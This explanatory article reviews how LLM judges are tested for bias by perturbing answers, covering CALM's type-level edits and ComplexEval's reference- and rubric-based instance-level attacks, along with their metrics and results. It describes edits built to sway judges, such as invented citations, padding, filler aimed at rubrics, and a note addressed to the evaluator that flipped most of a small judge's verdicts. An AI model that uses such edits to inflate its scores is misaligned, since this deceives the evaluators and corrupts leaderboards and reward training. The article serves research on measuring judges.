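# Measuring bias in LLM judges by perturbing what they read: instance-level attacks, type-level attacks and semantic constraints

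## LLM judges and how a perturbation test works

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often text written by another language model. It reads a question and either scores one answer, say 7 out of 10, or picks the better of two. Judges took over much of this work from automatic metrics and human graders. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) explains that metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which reveals little about whether a story is good, and that human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is cheap and can grade nearly anything, but it may not grade for the right reasons. One way to find out is to apply a perturbation, an edit to the answer that should make no difference, and see whether the verdict changes.

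LLM judges' verdicts are used in public leaderboards and in training reward models, whose scores steer the training of other models (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments in companies' production systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, relies on a judge for measures such as factual correctness, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) examines judges that label text as safe or unsafe. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) highlights the risk that a judge's bias will spread to the next model and grow when its verdicts are used in training.

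Gu and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the item to grade, $C$ is the context around it (instructions, scoring scale, any further material), and $\oplus$ joins the two into one input. From that input the model generates the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$, piece by piece, as it would generate any other text. Nothing in this procedure fences off the parts of the input that ought to count. The correctness of an argument reaches the judge in the same stream of text as its length and its wording, and any of these can shift the verdict.

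### What a judge reads besides the answer

For hard tasks, evaluators usually give the judge some help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, the study that introduced the ComplexEval benchmark, call this help auxiliary information and sort it into three kinds:

- A reference answer is a correct or high-quality answer to compare against, such as the official solution to an Olympiad mathematics problem.
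- A rubric sets out the scoring criteria. One of ComplexEval's rubrics, for open questions, gives 45% of the weight to factual accuracy, 20% each to completeness and clarity, 10% to language and 5% to originality.
- Background knowledge is context that the judge needs to follow the answer, such as a character's profile when the answer is a piece of role-play.

All six judges in ComplexEval matched the known preference between two unedited answers more often with a reference than without one. But a judge may also reward an answer for resembling the reference, so a wrong proof could get credit for sharing the official solution's phrasing.

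### Bias and noise

A judge has a bias when something that should not matter shifts its verdicts in the same direction over many items. Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. Length bias is usually a preference for the longer answer. What should not matter depends on what the judge is grading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to an answer's tone, which matters if the criterion is tone but not if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence.

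Judges also change their verdicts when nobody has edited the answers. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the majority verdict for their pair. The figure is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Some of it may also be position bias, because the order of the two answers varied at random from run to run.

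Low noise in a judge's verdicts isn't evidence of low bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this among 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test-retest reliability above 0.95 (1 means that the judge always gives the same verdict on a repeated comparison), but they also had the two largest position biases in the group, 0.125 and 0.192 away from an even split between the two positions.

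Newer judges do better on some of these measures, though unevenly. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.004 away from an even split, while GPT-5.4, released a month later, was 0.083 away. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and finds that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges can be less brittle but are still measurably biased.

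### The paired test

Position bias is easy to measure because swapping two answers doesn't change their text. Most other suspected biases concern the text itself, and they are hard to isolate by comparing unaltered answers. Norman and colleagues used such answers to test whether longer ones win more often, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But longer answers also differ from shorter ones in other ways, such as being more thorough or padded. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that length has no effect or that two effects cancel.

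A perturbation test creates its own comparison instead:

1. The judge grades the original answer.
2. A researcher, or more often a language model (the attacker model), edits the answer to strengthen one bias-related feature, meaning a property that should not affect the verdict but may.
3. The same judge grades the edited answer, with the same question, instructions and auxiliary information.
4. The researcher compares the two verdicts.

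If the judge compares two answers, the tester can edit the weaker one. The edit should not change the quality order, meaning which answer is really better, so a judge that switches to the weaker answer after the edit has made a new mistake.

Suppose the verdict changes on 20 of 100 items after an edit. Some or all of these changes may be noise, so the test needs a baseline, which comes from judging the originals twice and counting the verdicts that change without any edit. This baseline is easy to underestimate. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, but a paired test compares two single runs, which disagree with each other more often than one run departs from the majority. For an item with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 24% of the time. On items like that, 20 changes in 100 would be no evidence of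 bias.

The same problem appears in ComplexEval, where the rule for a successful attack counted between 4% and 27% of unattacked baseline samples as successes, depending on the judge and the task. Setting the judge's temperature (the parameter that controls randomness in its output) to zero reduces the problem, but Yagubyan found that some inconsistency remains. Averaging over many items also helps, but only partly. *MÖVE* reran its judge-based metrics ten times on 200 items per task, and the remaining uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. Studies of judge bias therefore often report a consistency rate (the share of verdicts that stay the same on rejudging) alongside the robustness rate (the share that stay the same after the edit).

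The test can also fail because the edit changes the answer's quality, and rejudging doesn't fix this. For example, the attacker model might rewrite a flawed proof in the style of the official solution and repair the flaw along the way. The judge would be right to raise the score, but the test would record a bias. Conversely, an edit that makes the answer clumsier can hide a real bias, because the judge may take off for clumsiness what it added for style. Gu and colleagues note that even lengthening an answer without adding information, a common way to test for length bias, may alter its fluency or style. Researchers therefore put semantic constraints on the edit, which are limits meant to keep the answer's meaning, correctness or quality unchanged, and someone then has to check that the constraints worked.

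### One edit per answer, or one recipe for all

Suppose a judge grades a set of flawed proofs, each against its own official solution, and gives credit for resemblance to that reference. A tester can write the edits in two ways.

In an instance-level attack, the attacker model reads one proof and its reference and makes whatever changes bring the proof closer to the reference. It might copy the reference's opening sentence into one proof, mention the same theorem as the reference in another, and split a third into the same cases. In a type-level attack, the researcher chooses one instruction in advance, such as "copy the reference's notation and layout", and applies it to every proof in the set. The kind of change is always the same, though the results differ because each reference has its own notation. Under either method, the edited proof must keep the original's flaw. For example, if step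 three of the original divides by zero, step three of the edited version must do so too.

ComplexEval uses both and calls them the Comprehensive Attack (instance-level) and the Targeted Attack (type-level). A type-level attack makes it easier to identify why scores changed. If scores rise after every proof is edited to match its reference's notation and layout, then notation and layout are the likely cause. When each proof gets a different edit, a rise in scores probably comes from some kind of resemblance to the reference, but it is hard to tell which kind. However, an instance-level attack lets the attacker model choose its own edits, so it may find a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

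The word "attack" comes from security research and is a little misleading here. Some people craft text purely to win a high score from a judge, regardless of its quality. Gu and colleagues treat this manipulation as a separate subject from bias, mostly because bias studies use naturally occurring text while manipulation studies use text made for the purpose. Perturbation tests do not fit that division well, since their samples are artificial too, and they are easier to distinguish from manipulation by their purpose. A measurement depends most on knowing whether the answer's quality changed and which feature changed the judge's score, and someone who only wants a high score has no reason to care about either.

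### Older tests of the same kind

Researchers were comparing predictions before and after a harmless edit well before LLM judges became common. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did it for models that answer questions or classify the sentiment of film reviews. They defined a semantically equivalent adversary as an edited input $x'$ that means the same as the original $x$ but gets a different prediction from the model $f$:

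$$\mathrm{SEA}(x, x') = \mathbb{1}\left[\,\mathrm{SemEq}(x, x') \wedge f(x) \neq f(x')\,\right]$$

$\mathrm{SemEq}$ is 1 if the two texts have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and the whole expression is 1 only if both conditions hold. To find such edits for a single input, they generated paraphrases with translation models until the prediction changed. They then looked for simple replacement rules that produce such edits for many inputs, such as contracting "What is" to "What's". A model answered "chum salmon" to "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" but "keta" when the question began with "What's". Another rule doubled the question mark, which made the model wrong on about 3% of the validation examples. The same distinction separates instance-level attacks, which edit one input, from type-level attacks, which apply one rule to many.

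The 2018 study also shows how much these tests depend on $\mathrm{SemEq}$. Human experts reviewed the rules that the software proposed and, on average, accepted 17.32 out of 20 as preserving the meaning for film reviews, but only 8.69 out of 20 for questions about images. The researchers used only inputs that the model had got right, so every changed prediction was a mistake. Tests of judges often lack this advantage, because a judge's original verdict may already be wrong and an edit can then move it towards the right one.

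Two years later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general testing method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the prediction, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of these. Its directional tests make an edit whose effect on the prediction has a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs the correct label for the original text, so both work well for LLM judges. People may never agree on whether a story deserves a 6 or a 7 but still agree that a new layout should not change its score.

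Most perturbation tests of judges are invariance tests, which a judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass. Chen and colleagues therefore tested seven judges with both harmless edits and edits that changed the meaning. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The harmless edits changed only things like formatting or the order of clauses. The others changed the claim, for instance from a method that may improve performance in one river basin to a method that improves it in all basins, and human annotators decided which way the correct verdict should move. The researchers set the cut-off on the judges' scores so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same under the harmless edits. At that cut-off, 94.5% stayed the same, but when an edit changed the claim, the verdict moved only 31.9% of the time.

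## CALM: one editing rule for each bias

CALM tests LLM judges for twelve suspected biases. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote one editing rule for each bias and applied it to every item, so CALM's attacks are type-level. ComplexEval took its general approach from CALM, which Li and colleagues cite as their precedent for having an attacker model amplify bias-related features. Their own edits, however, draw on references and rubrics.

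CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) first appeared as a preprint in October 2024. It tests six judges, all models of that year: GPT-3.5 Turbo (called ChatGPT in the results), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B. Their scores are now outdated, but researchers still use the tests. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, includes CALM among the benchmarks for newer judges such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) covers nine of CALM's twelve biases.

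### What the edits change

Ye and colleagues call their design "attack-and-detect". They write the judge's input as $P = (I, Q, R)$, where $I$ is the instructions, $Q$ the question and $R$ the answer or answers. The attack edits either the answers, replacing $R$ with $g(R)$, or the instructions, replacing $I$ with $g(I)$. They then compare the judge's verdicts before and after the edit, as in any paired test.

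| Bias | Suspected fault in the judge | What CALM changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | Prefers longer answers | Pads the worse answer with redundant sentences |
| Fallacy oversight | Ignores bad reasoning if the result is right | Wrecks the better answer's reasoning but keeps its conclusion |
| Sentiment | Reacts to emotional tone | Makes one answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful |
| Authority | Trusts anything with a source | Attaches an invented book, quotation or web address |
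| Position | Prefers a place in the order | Reorders the answers |
| Compassion fade | Treats well-known models differently | Reveals which model wrote each answer |
| Bandwagon | Follows the majority | Adds that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | Attends to irrelevant details | Adds that one assistant loves eating pasta |
| Diversity | Reacts to the author's identity | Adds that the author is, for example, Muslim or a refugee |
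| Chain of thought | Judges differently when it reasons first | Tells the judge to solve the question itself before comparing |
| Self-enhancement | Favours its own answers | Has judges score their own and each other's answers |
| Refinement awareness | Scores an answer differently if it knows the answer is a revision | Shows the judge the earlier draft |

An attacker model writes the new text for verbosity, fallacy oversight, sentiment and authority. Ye and colleagues' overview diagram shows GPT-4o as the attacker, but their appendix lists GPT-4-Turbo for all four biases. GPT-4-Turbo is also one of the judges.

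The bandwagon, distraction and diversity tests add a sentence to the judge's instructions and leave the answers unchanged. A big advantage is that the quality order of the answers can't change. But it's not obvious that a judge should ignore every such sentence. If 90% of people really preferred one answer, that would be some evidence that it was better. In one of the published examples, GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread and reversed its verdict after reading that 70% of people preferred the other one, citing "general consensus" in its explanation.

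The results suggest that the judges didn't use the stated majority as evidence. If they had, a larger majority should have changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4-Turbo's robustness rate was 0.635 with a stated majority of 60% and 0.623 with one of 90%, a difference too small to mean much on 150 pairs. Claude 3.5 changed its verdict more often at 60% than at 90%.

Comparisons between biases are harder to interpret, because CALM's standard judging prompt warns the judge not to be influenced by length, order or the assistants' names, but doesn't mention tone, citations or majorities. CALM therefore measures the verbosity bias that remains after a warning, but measures sentiment bias without one. This may partly explain why padding had much less effect than emotional tone.

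### Robustness rate and consistency rate

Each judge first gives a verdict $y_i$ on pair $i$. It then judges the pair twice more, once with nothing changed ($y_i^{\mathrm{rand}}$) and once with the edit ($\hat{y}_i$). Over a dataset $D$, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{1}\left[y_i = \hat{y}_i\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{1}\left[y_i = y_i^{\mathrm{rand}}\right]$$

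CR is the baseline for noise, which matters here because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7.

GPT-4-Turbo's results show how much the baseline matters. On sentiment, 34.7% of its verdicts changed after the edit (RR 0.653), and only about 1% would have changed without one (CR 0.990). On bandwagon, slightly more verdicts changed after the edit, 36.2% (RR 0.638), but the pairs came from a different dataset, where about 14.4% changed with no edit (CR 0.856). The gap between CR and RR is therefore larger for sentiment (0.337) than for bandwagon (0.218), even though bandwagon has the lower RR. Ye and colleagues publish this gap as the Bias Impact Score.

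The baseline may not fit the bandwagon test exactly, since there is one CR per dataset and the test used 150 of that dataset's 439 pairs. There is also a deeper problem with the subtraction. Suppose that a judge picks answer A with probability $p$ before the edit and $q$ after it, and that its runs are independent. Two unedited runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while an unedited and an edited run agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The expected gap for that pair is

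$$\mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR} = (2p - 1)(p - q)$$

If $p = 0.5$, the gap is zero whatever $q$ is. A judge that chose between two answers at random before the edit, and always picks the one with the fake citation after it, has a gap of zero on that pair. If the edit makes the judge more likely to pick the answer it already favoured, the gap is negative. GPT-4-Turbo's RR for compassion fade was slightly higher than its CR (0.858 against 0.856), though a difference that small could easily be chance. So the gap mostly detects edits that reverse a clear preference, and it understates bias on pairs where the judge was undecided.

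### Close pairs and distant pairs

CALM draws on three datasets:

- The fact-related dataset has 500 questions from two mathematics collections (GSM8K and MATH) and a school science collection (ScienceQA). GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each. Its instructions were to keep both correct, complete and about equally long, and to make the worse one less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user. The verbosity, fallacy oversight and sentiment tests use these pairs.
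- The alignment dataset has 439 pairs from public collections for preference training, in which each question comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They include code, role-play and questions that test truthfulness. Most of the other tests use these pairs.
- The refinement dataset has 500 mostly open questions whose answers leave room for improvement. CALM uses it only for refinement awareness.

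Ye and colleagues conclude that bias is more pronounced on the alignment dataset, and they attribute this to its answers being closer in quality. If a fake citation is worth half a point to a judge, it can easily decide between two nearly level answers, but it won't rescue one that the judge would otherwise put three points behind. The consistency rates fit this explanation. They range from 0.970 to 0.999 on the fact-related pairs and from 0.856 to 0.925 on the alignment pairs, where the judges were evidently less settled.

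The evidence for the conclusion is weaker than it looks. All six judges had a lower average RR on the alignment dataset (GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 0.80 there and 0.89 on the fact-related one). But part of that difference is noise, and after subtracting it with the Bias Impact Score, four of the six judges show a larger average effect on the fact-related dataset. GPT-4-Turbo's average effect is 0.144 there and 0.065 on the alignment dataset. This reversal is entirely due to sentiment bias, and excluding it makes the effect larger on the alignment dataset for all six judges.

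Ye and colleagues ran different biases on the two datasets, so none of these averages can separate the effect of how close the answers are from the effect of the kind of bias. Separating them would require attaching the same citations to close pairs and to distant ones. That comparison would also need a better measure, because the gap between CR and RR understates bias on undecided pairs.

### Which way the judge leans

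RR counts a changed verdict in either direction. If a judge's RR on the authority test is 0.80, its verdict changed on a fifth of the pairs. It may have switched to the answer with the fake citation, or away from it because the source looked invented. In one of CALM's examples, two answers agree that extreme poverty has fallen, and GPT-3.5 Turbo switches to the weaker one after an invented web address is added to it, praising the statistics cited there in its explanation. This is clearly authority bias, but RR would count a switch *away* from the fake source the same way.

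*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* makes the same point about citations, padding and notes about identity, each of which could help or hurt an answer. CALM pads only the worse answer. If a judge dislikes padding and already prefers the better answer, padding the worse one won't change its choice, so the test will record no bias. The 2026 study therefore also adds padding and citations to the better answer.

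Ye and colleagues did this for sentiment, and the breakdown is much more informative than the headline score. GPT-4-Turbo's 0.653 is the average of eight figures, one for each of four emotions added to either the better or the worse answer. The average RR was 0.91 when the emotion was in the worse answer and 0.39 when it was in the better one. Fear in the better answer did the most damage, with an RR of 0.254, which means about three in four verdicts changed. Cheerfulness in the better answer did the least, with an RR of 0.682. GPT-4-Turbo evidently penalizes emotional answers strongly. If it favored them just as strongly, the two averages would be roughly reversed and the headline score could still be 0.653.

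The measure for self-enhancement originally had a similar fault. It compares the score a judge gives its own answers with the score other judges give them. In the preprint, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the absolute value of the difference, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error of 8.91% even though it had scored its own answers *lower* than the others did. The published version keeps the sign, and with revised scores GPT-3.5 Turbo is at −16.64% and GPT-4-Turbo at +9.40%. A positive figure still doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that scores all answers generously would have one too.

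Another way to fix the direction is to edit only the wrong answer and count only the correct verdicts that the edit reverses. Subramanian does this with a cruder attack than any in CALM, adding a note to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer. The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5 and 77.3% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model.

### When an unchanged verdict may be wrong

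Ye and colleagues require that an edit leave the answer's correctness unchanged and preserve its meaning as far as possible. The edit must also change the answer enough to expose a bias. These requirements conflict, and some of CALM's edits clearly meet the first only in part in order to meet the second.

The fallacy-oversight edit is the clearest case. The attacker model must make the better answer's reasoning "completely chaotic and incorrect" while keeping its conclusion. This makes the answer worse, and probably worse than the other answer, which is unclear but correct, so a good judge should usually change its verdict. Ye and colleagues count a changed verdict as correct in their appendix, but in their main results they report the scores as robustness rates, which by their formula are higher when verdicts stay the same.

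Claude 3.5's score of 0.985, the best of the six, can therefore be read in two opposite ways. Under the appendix's rule, Claude rejected the wrecked answer almost every time, but under the formula, it kept its original verdict almost every time, which would be a very bad result. The Bias Impact Score subtracts this figure from CR, which makes sense only on the second reading. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict. Even the appendix's rule works only if the judge originally chose the better answer, because a judge that already preferred the other one should keep its verdict.

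The sentiment edit has a milder version of the problem. The judging prompt asks about helpfulness, and the better answers in the fact-related dataset are better partly because they satisfy the user more. Making such an answer angry removes some of that advantage. In CALM's example, the question is whether "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 first chose the plainer of two answers, then switched after the attacker model rewrote that answer in an angry tone, because the "confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". That seems like a fair reason to rate an answer as less helpful.

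The same example casts some doubt on the original answers too. The supposedly better answer wrongly states that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, and Claude called it accurate both times.

Even the padding edit can change more than length, a risk that Gu and colleagues pointed out. The attacker model is instructed not to add information or change the style, but in CALM's illustration of the method, the padded version of a terse dot product calculation adds "ya know?" and "it's like".

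The preprint had no human check of the edits. For the published version, five undergraduate and PhD students with experience in language processing reviewed the answers edited to test verbosity, fallacy oversight and sentiment, and a majority vote decided each case. They found the intended bias in 98.4% to 100% of the answers, depending on the edit. They found no unintended bias in 92.8% of the padded answers, 90.2% of those with damaged reasoning and 93.0% to 97.4% of the emotional ones. The check didn't cover the fake citations. The students were asked whether the essential information was still there, but not whether the better answer was still better. Some later benchmarks did ask people that directly.

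A few faulty edits don't matter much for sentiment, because the gap between CR and RR was at least 0.19 for every judge and around 0.3 for most. For verbosity, they could in principle account for the whole effect in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The students found an unintended bias in 7.2% of the padded answers, while padding changed only 2.1% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 4.7% of Claude 3.5's beyond the noise.

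## ComplexEval-Basic: a different edit for each answer

CALM's edits don't depend on any help the judge gets, such as a reference answer or a rubric. Li and colleagues built ComplexEval to test whether such help creates biases of its own. They show the attacker model the reference or the rubric and tell it to edit the answer accordingly. The reference and the rubric stay the same.

The benchmark has two tiers. ComplexEval-Basic contains 1,056 pairs of answers to fairly ordinary requests and uses instance-level edits. ComplexEval-Advanced contains 400 single answers to harder tasks (Olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play) and uses type-level edits to test separately for named biases, such as favouring an answer that shares the reference's format.

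Li and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, that November. The conference version has the subtitle "Your Guidance and Provided Knowledge are biasing LLM Judges in Complex Evaluation", while one preprint has "When Complex Evaluation Context Benefits yet Biases LLM Judges". Both abstracts mention six biases, but the preprint defines and gives results for only five.

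### Where the pairs and their labels come from

The answer pairs come from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models. Its requests come mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and its answers come from a range of language models. GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, using up to five desirable features that it had proposed for that request. The higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled the better one. To keep the comparisons difficult, *RMB* included only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points.

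The "known" preferences are therefore another LLM judge's verdicts. Human annotators who compared a sample of the pairs for Zhou and colleagues agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 75.4% of those about helpfulness. ComplexEval-Basic measures accuracy against the same labels, so a judge with exactly the annotators' preferences would score only about 75%. The best judge in the study scored 76.33% with a reference. Many of the remaining "errors" are probably defensible, and in a fair number of pairs the attacker model may have edited the answer that people preferred.

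RMB has no reference answers or rubrics, so Li and colleagues generated both. They chose DeepSeek-V3 to write the references because most of the models that had answered RMB's requests were small. But some of the answers came from larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and it's hard to see why a DeepSeek-V3 reference would reliably be better than those. For the rubrics, they gave a model a few worked examples and had it write scoring criteria suited to each domain.

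### How the attacker model edits the weaker answer

Li and colleagues write the instance-level attack as

$$x_i' = \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{CA}}(x_i, A_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the original answer, $A_i$ is the auxiliary information for that item, and $x_i'$ is the edited answer. $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{CA}}$ is the attacker model carrying out the Comprehensive Attack . In ComplexEval-Basic, $x_i$ is always the weaker answer of the pair and $A_i$ is either the reference or the rubric. Each pair therefore has two attacked versions, and GPT-4o-mini writes both.

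In the reference-based version, GPT-4o-mini receives the weaker answer and the reference. The edits suggested in its instructions are replacing a few terms with the reference's equivalents, borrowing a transitional phrase, and framing the answer as the reference does. For example, "There are three main reasons" might become "Three key factors are". It must not change the facts or the reasoning.

The rubric-based version is meant to make the answer appear to meet more of the criteria without fixing its real faults. GPT-4o-mini might add a correct but trivial fact to gain marks for accuracy, a filler sentence such as "Multiple factors exist" for completeness, or a "Furthermore" for clarity.

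The reference-based edit differs from answer to answer because every reference has its own terms and structure. The rubric-based edit varies less, since the published prompt for open questions has a fixed list of tricks under each criterion and a space only for the answer. The prompt's weights also differ slightly from those in the published rubric (40% for factual accuracy instead of 45%). GPT-4o-mini still has to choose which trivial fact to add, but one could fairly call the rubric-based edit a type-level attack on a single domain.

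Editing only the weaker answer also shows whether a judge is biased for or against the edit, which most of CALM's results don't. The judge's accuracy falls if the bias is for the edit and rises if it is against.

### Why the scores need a tie margin

The judge never sees the two answers together. It scores each one separately, which rules out position bias, and Li and colleagues then compare the scores. If $S_c$ is the score of the better answer and $S_r$ the score of the weaker one, the outcome is

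$$J = \begin{cases} 1, & S_c > S_r + \theta \\ 0.5, & |S_c - S_r| \le \theta \\ 0, & S_c < S_r - \theta \end{cases}$$

with $\theta = 0.5$. A 7 and a 7.5 therefore count as a tie.

Li and colleagues added this margin after GPT-4o-mini outscored DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, without it. When only identical scores counted as ties, each worth half a point, GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy of the six judges working without help, at 77.95%, and DeepSeek-R1 had 74.11%. When ties were worth nothing, GPT-4o-mini dropped to 65.35%. If both of its figures cover the same pairs, it gave identical scores on about 25% of them (twice the difference between the two accuracies), and DeepSeek-R1 did so on about 12%. Li and colleagues concluded that weaker models can't tell the answers apart and gain from the half points. The margin treats near-identical scores from the more discriminating judges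 as ties too. With it, GPT-4o-mini scores 67.52% and DeepSeek-R1 72.32%.

The original result may have been fair. A judge that guesses on a pair is right half the time, so on average it scores the same as a judge that calls a tie. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini contradicted the labels on about 9% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on about 20%. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's preferences are closer to those of GPT-4-Turbo, which supplied the labels and comes from the same company.

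The choice of tie rule also changes how much a reference appears to help. With a reference, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the original pairs rises by 5.73 points if identical scores count as half a point, by 3.17 if they count as zero, and by 0.57 with the margin. DeepSeek-V3's gains under the same three rules are 3.76, 1.98 and 4.74 points. The tie rule therefore affects which of the two judges appears to benefit more from a reference.

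The accuracy formula in the paper gives no credit for ties, but the appendix describes half credit. The main results fit half credit. Without a reference or rubric, all six judges have higher accuracies there than they did when identical scores earned nothing. If ties still earned nothing, the wider margin could only have lowered those accuracies. A judge that called every pair a tie would therefore score 50%, which is the baseline for the attacked results.

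### Results with references

Li and colleagues tested three general models and three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All six date from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without a reference in the judge's prompt.

| Judge | Original, no reference | Original, reference | Attacked, no reference | Attacked, reference | Swing |
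| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 69.81 | 60.94 | 60.47 | 3.14 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 68.62 | 72.62 | 62.10 | 60.95 | 5.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 73.98 | 59.72 | 58.06 | 6.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.32 | 72.89 | 64.31 | 59.81 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 70.64 | 56.72 | 56.53 | 3.31 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 73.58 | 76.33 | 64.90 | 63.90 | 3.75 |

Every judge does better with a reference than without one on the original pairs, but slightly worse on the attacked pairs. Li and colleagues present this reversal as their main evidence that references introduce a bias.

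The last column combines the two effects into a difference of differences:

$$\text{swing} = \left(\mathrm{ACC}^{\text{orig}}_{\text{ref}} - \mathrm{ACC}^{\text{orig}}_{\text{none}}\right) - \left(\mathrm{ACC}^{\text{att}}_{\text{ref}} - \mathrm{ACC}^{\text{att}}_{\text{none}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the change in accuracy due to the reference on original pairs, and the second is the same change on attacked pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the reference raises accuracy by 4.74 points on original pairs and lowers it by 1.66 on attacked pairs, a difference of 6.40. For DeepSeek-R1, it raises accuracy by 0.57 points on original pairs and lowers it by 4.50 on attacked pairs, a difference of 5.07.

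### Judges fall for the edit without seeing a reference

The largest effect in the table occurs when the judge's prompt contains no reference. In that setting, DeepSeek-V3 scores 69.24% on the original pairs and 59.72% on the attacked ones. The 9.52-point drop is half of its lead over a judge that always calls a tie. DeepSeek-V3 can't have favored the edited answer for resembling the reference, because it hadn't seen one.

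With the reference, DeepSeek-V3 falls 15.92 points, from 73.98% to 58.06%. About 60% of that fall would have happened without the reference. For the other judges, this share ranges from 56% (QwQ-32B) to 77% (GPT-4o-mini).

The edits may have improved the answers, in which case the judges were right to raise the scores. GPT-4o-mini had a decent DeepSeek-V3 answer to refer to while it edited a weaker one, so it may have replaced vague or wrong terms with the right ones.

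It's also possible that the edits only made the answers *look* better, for instance by tidying their structure. That would still be a bias, but a general one that a judge has with or without a reference. A preference for familiar wording could also contribute. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the edits, and as a judge it has the largest drop without a reference (10.80 points), but it may simply be the weakest of the six judges.

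A control edit would help separate these explanations. GPT-4o-mini could reword the same weak answers without seeing the reference, and the judges could score them again. If accuracy again fell by 9 or 10 points, the rewording would explain the drop. If it barely changed, the cause would be the references' style or content.

The swing is a better measure of bias from the reference than the total fall, because it subtracts the edit's effect on a judge that has no reference. But even an unbiased judge can show a swing. Suppose the edit made every weaker answer as good as the better one. A reference could then no longer help the judge choose between them, so the swing would equal all the accuracy the reference used to add. GPT-4o-mini's results look a bit like this, since a reference adds 3.12 points on the original pairs and makes almost no difference (−0.19) on the attacked ones.

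A loss of accuracy on the attacked pairs is harder to explain without bias, because the reference must then be pushing the judge towards the answer labelled as weaker. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 4.50 points is therefore the strongest evidence in this tier. Even this loss could occur without bias if many of the edited answers had become better than the answers they were paired with, since a reference would then help the judge notice. To rule that out, people would have to compare the edited answers with the ones labelled as better.

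### Results with rubrics

The same calculation for rubrics gives smaller numbers.

| Judge | Original, no rubric | Original, rubric | Attacked, no rubric | Attacked, rubric | Swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 66.89 | 65.01 | 64.42 | 0.34 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 68.62 | 70.30 | 68.67 | 66.51 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 69.78 | 67.20 | 66.32 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.32 | 72.72 | 71.47 | 69.26 | 2.61 |
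| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 70.80 | 63.64 | 63.53 | 3.39 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 73.58 | 74.15 | 71.25 | 71.11 | 0.71 |

Rubrics don't help much on the original pairs, except perhaps for GPT-4o-mini. This may be because GPT-4-Turbo based the labels on features specific to each request, which criteria for a whole domain don't capture.

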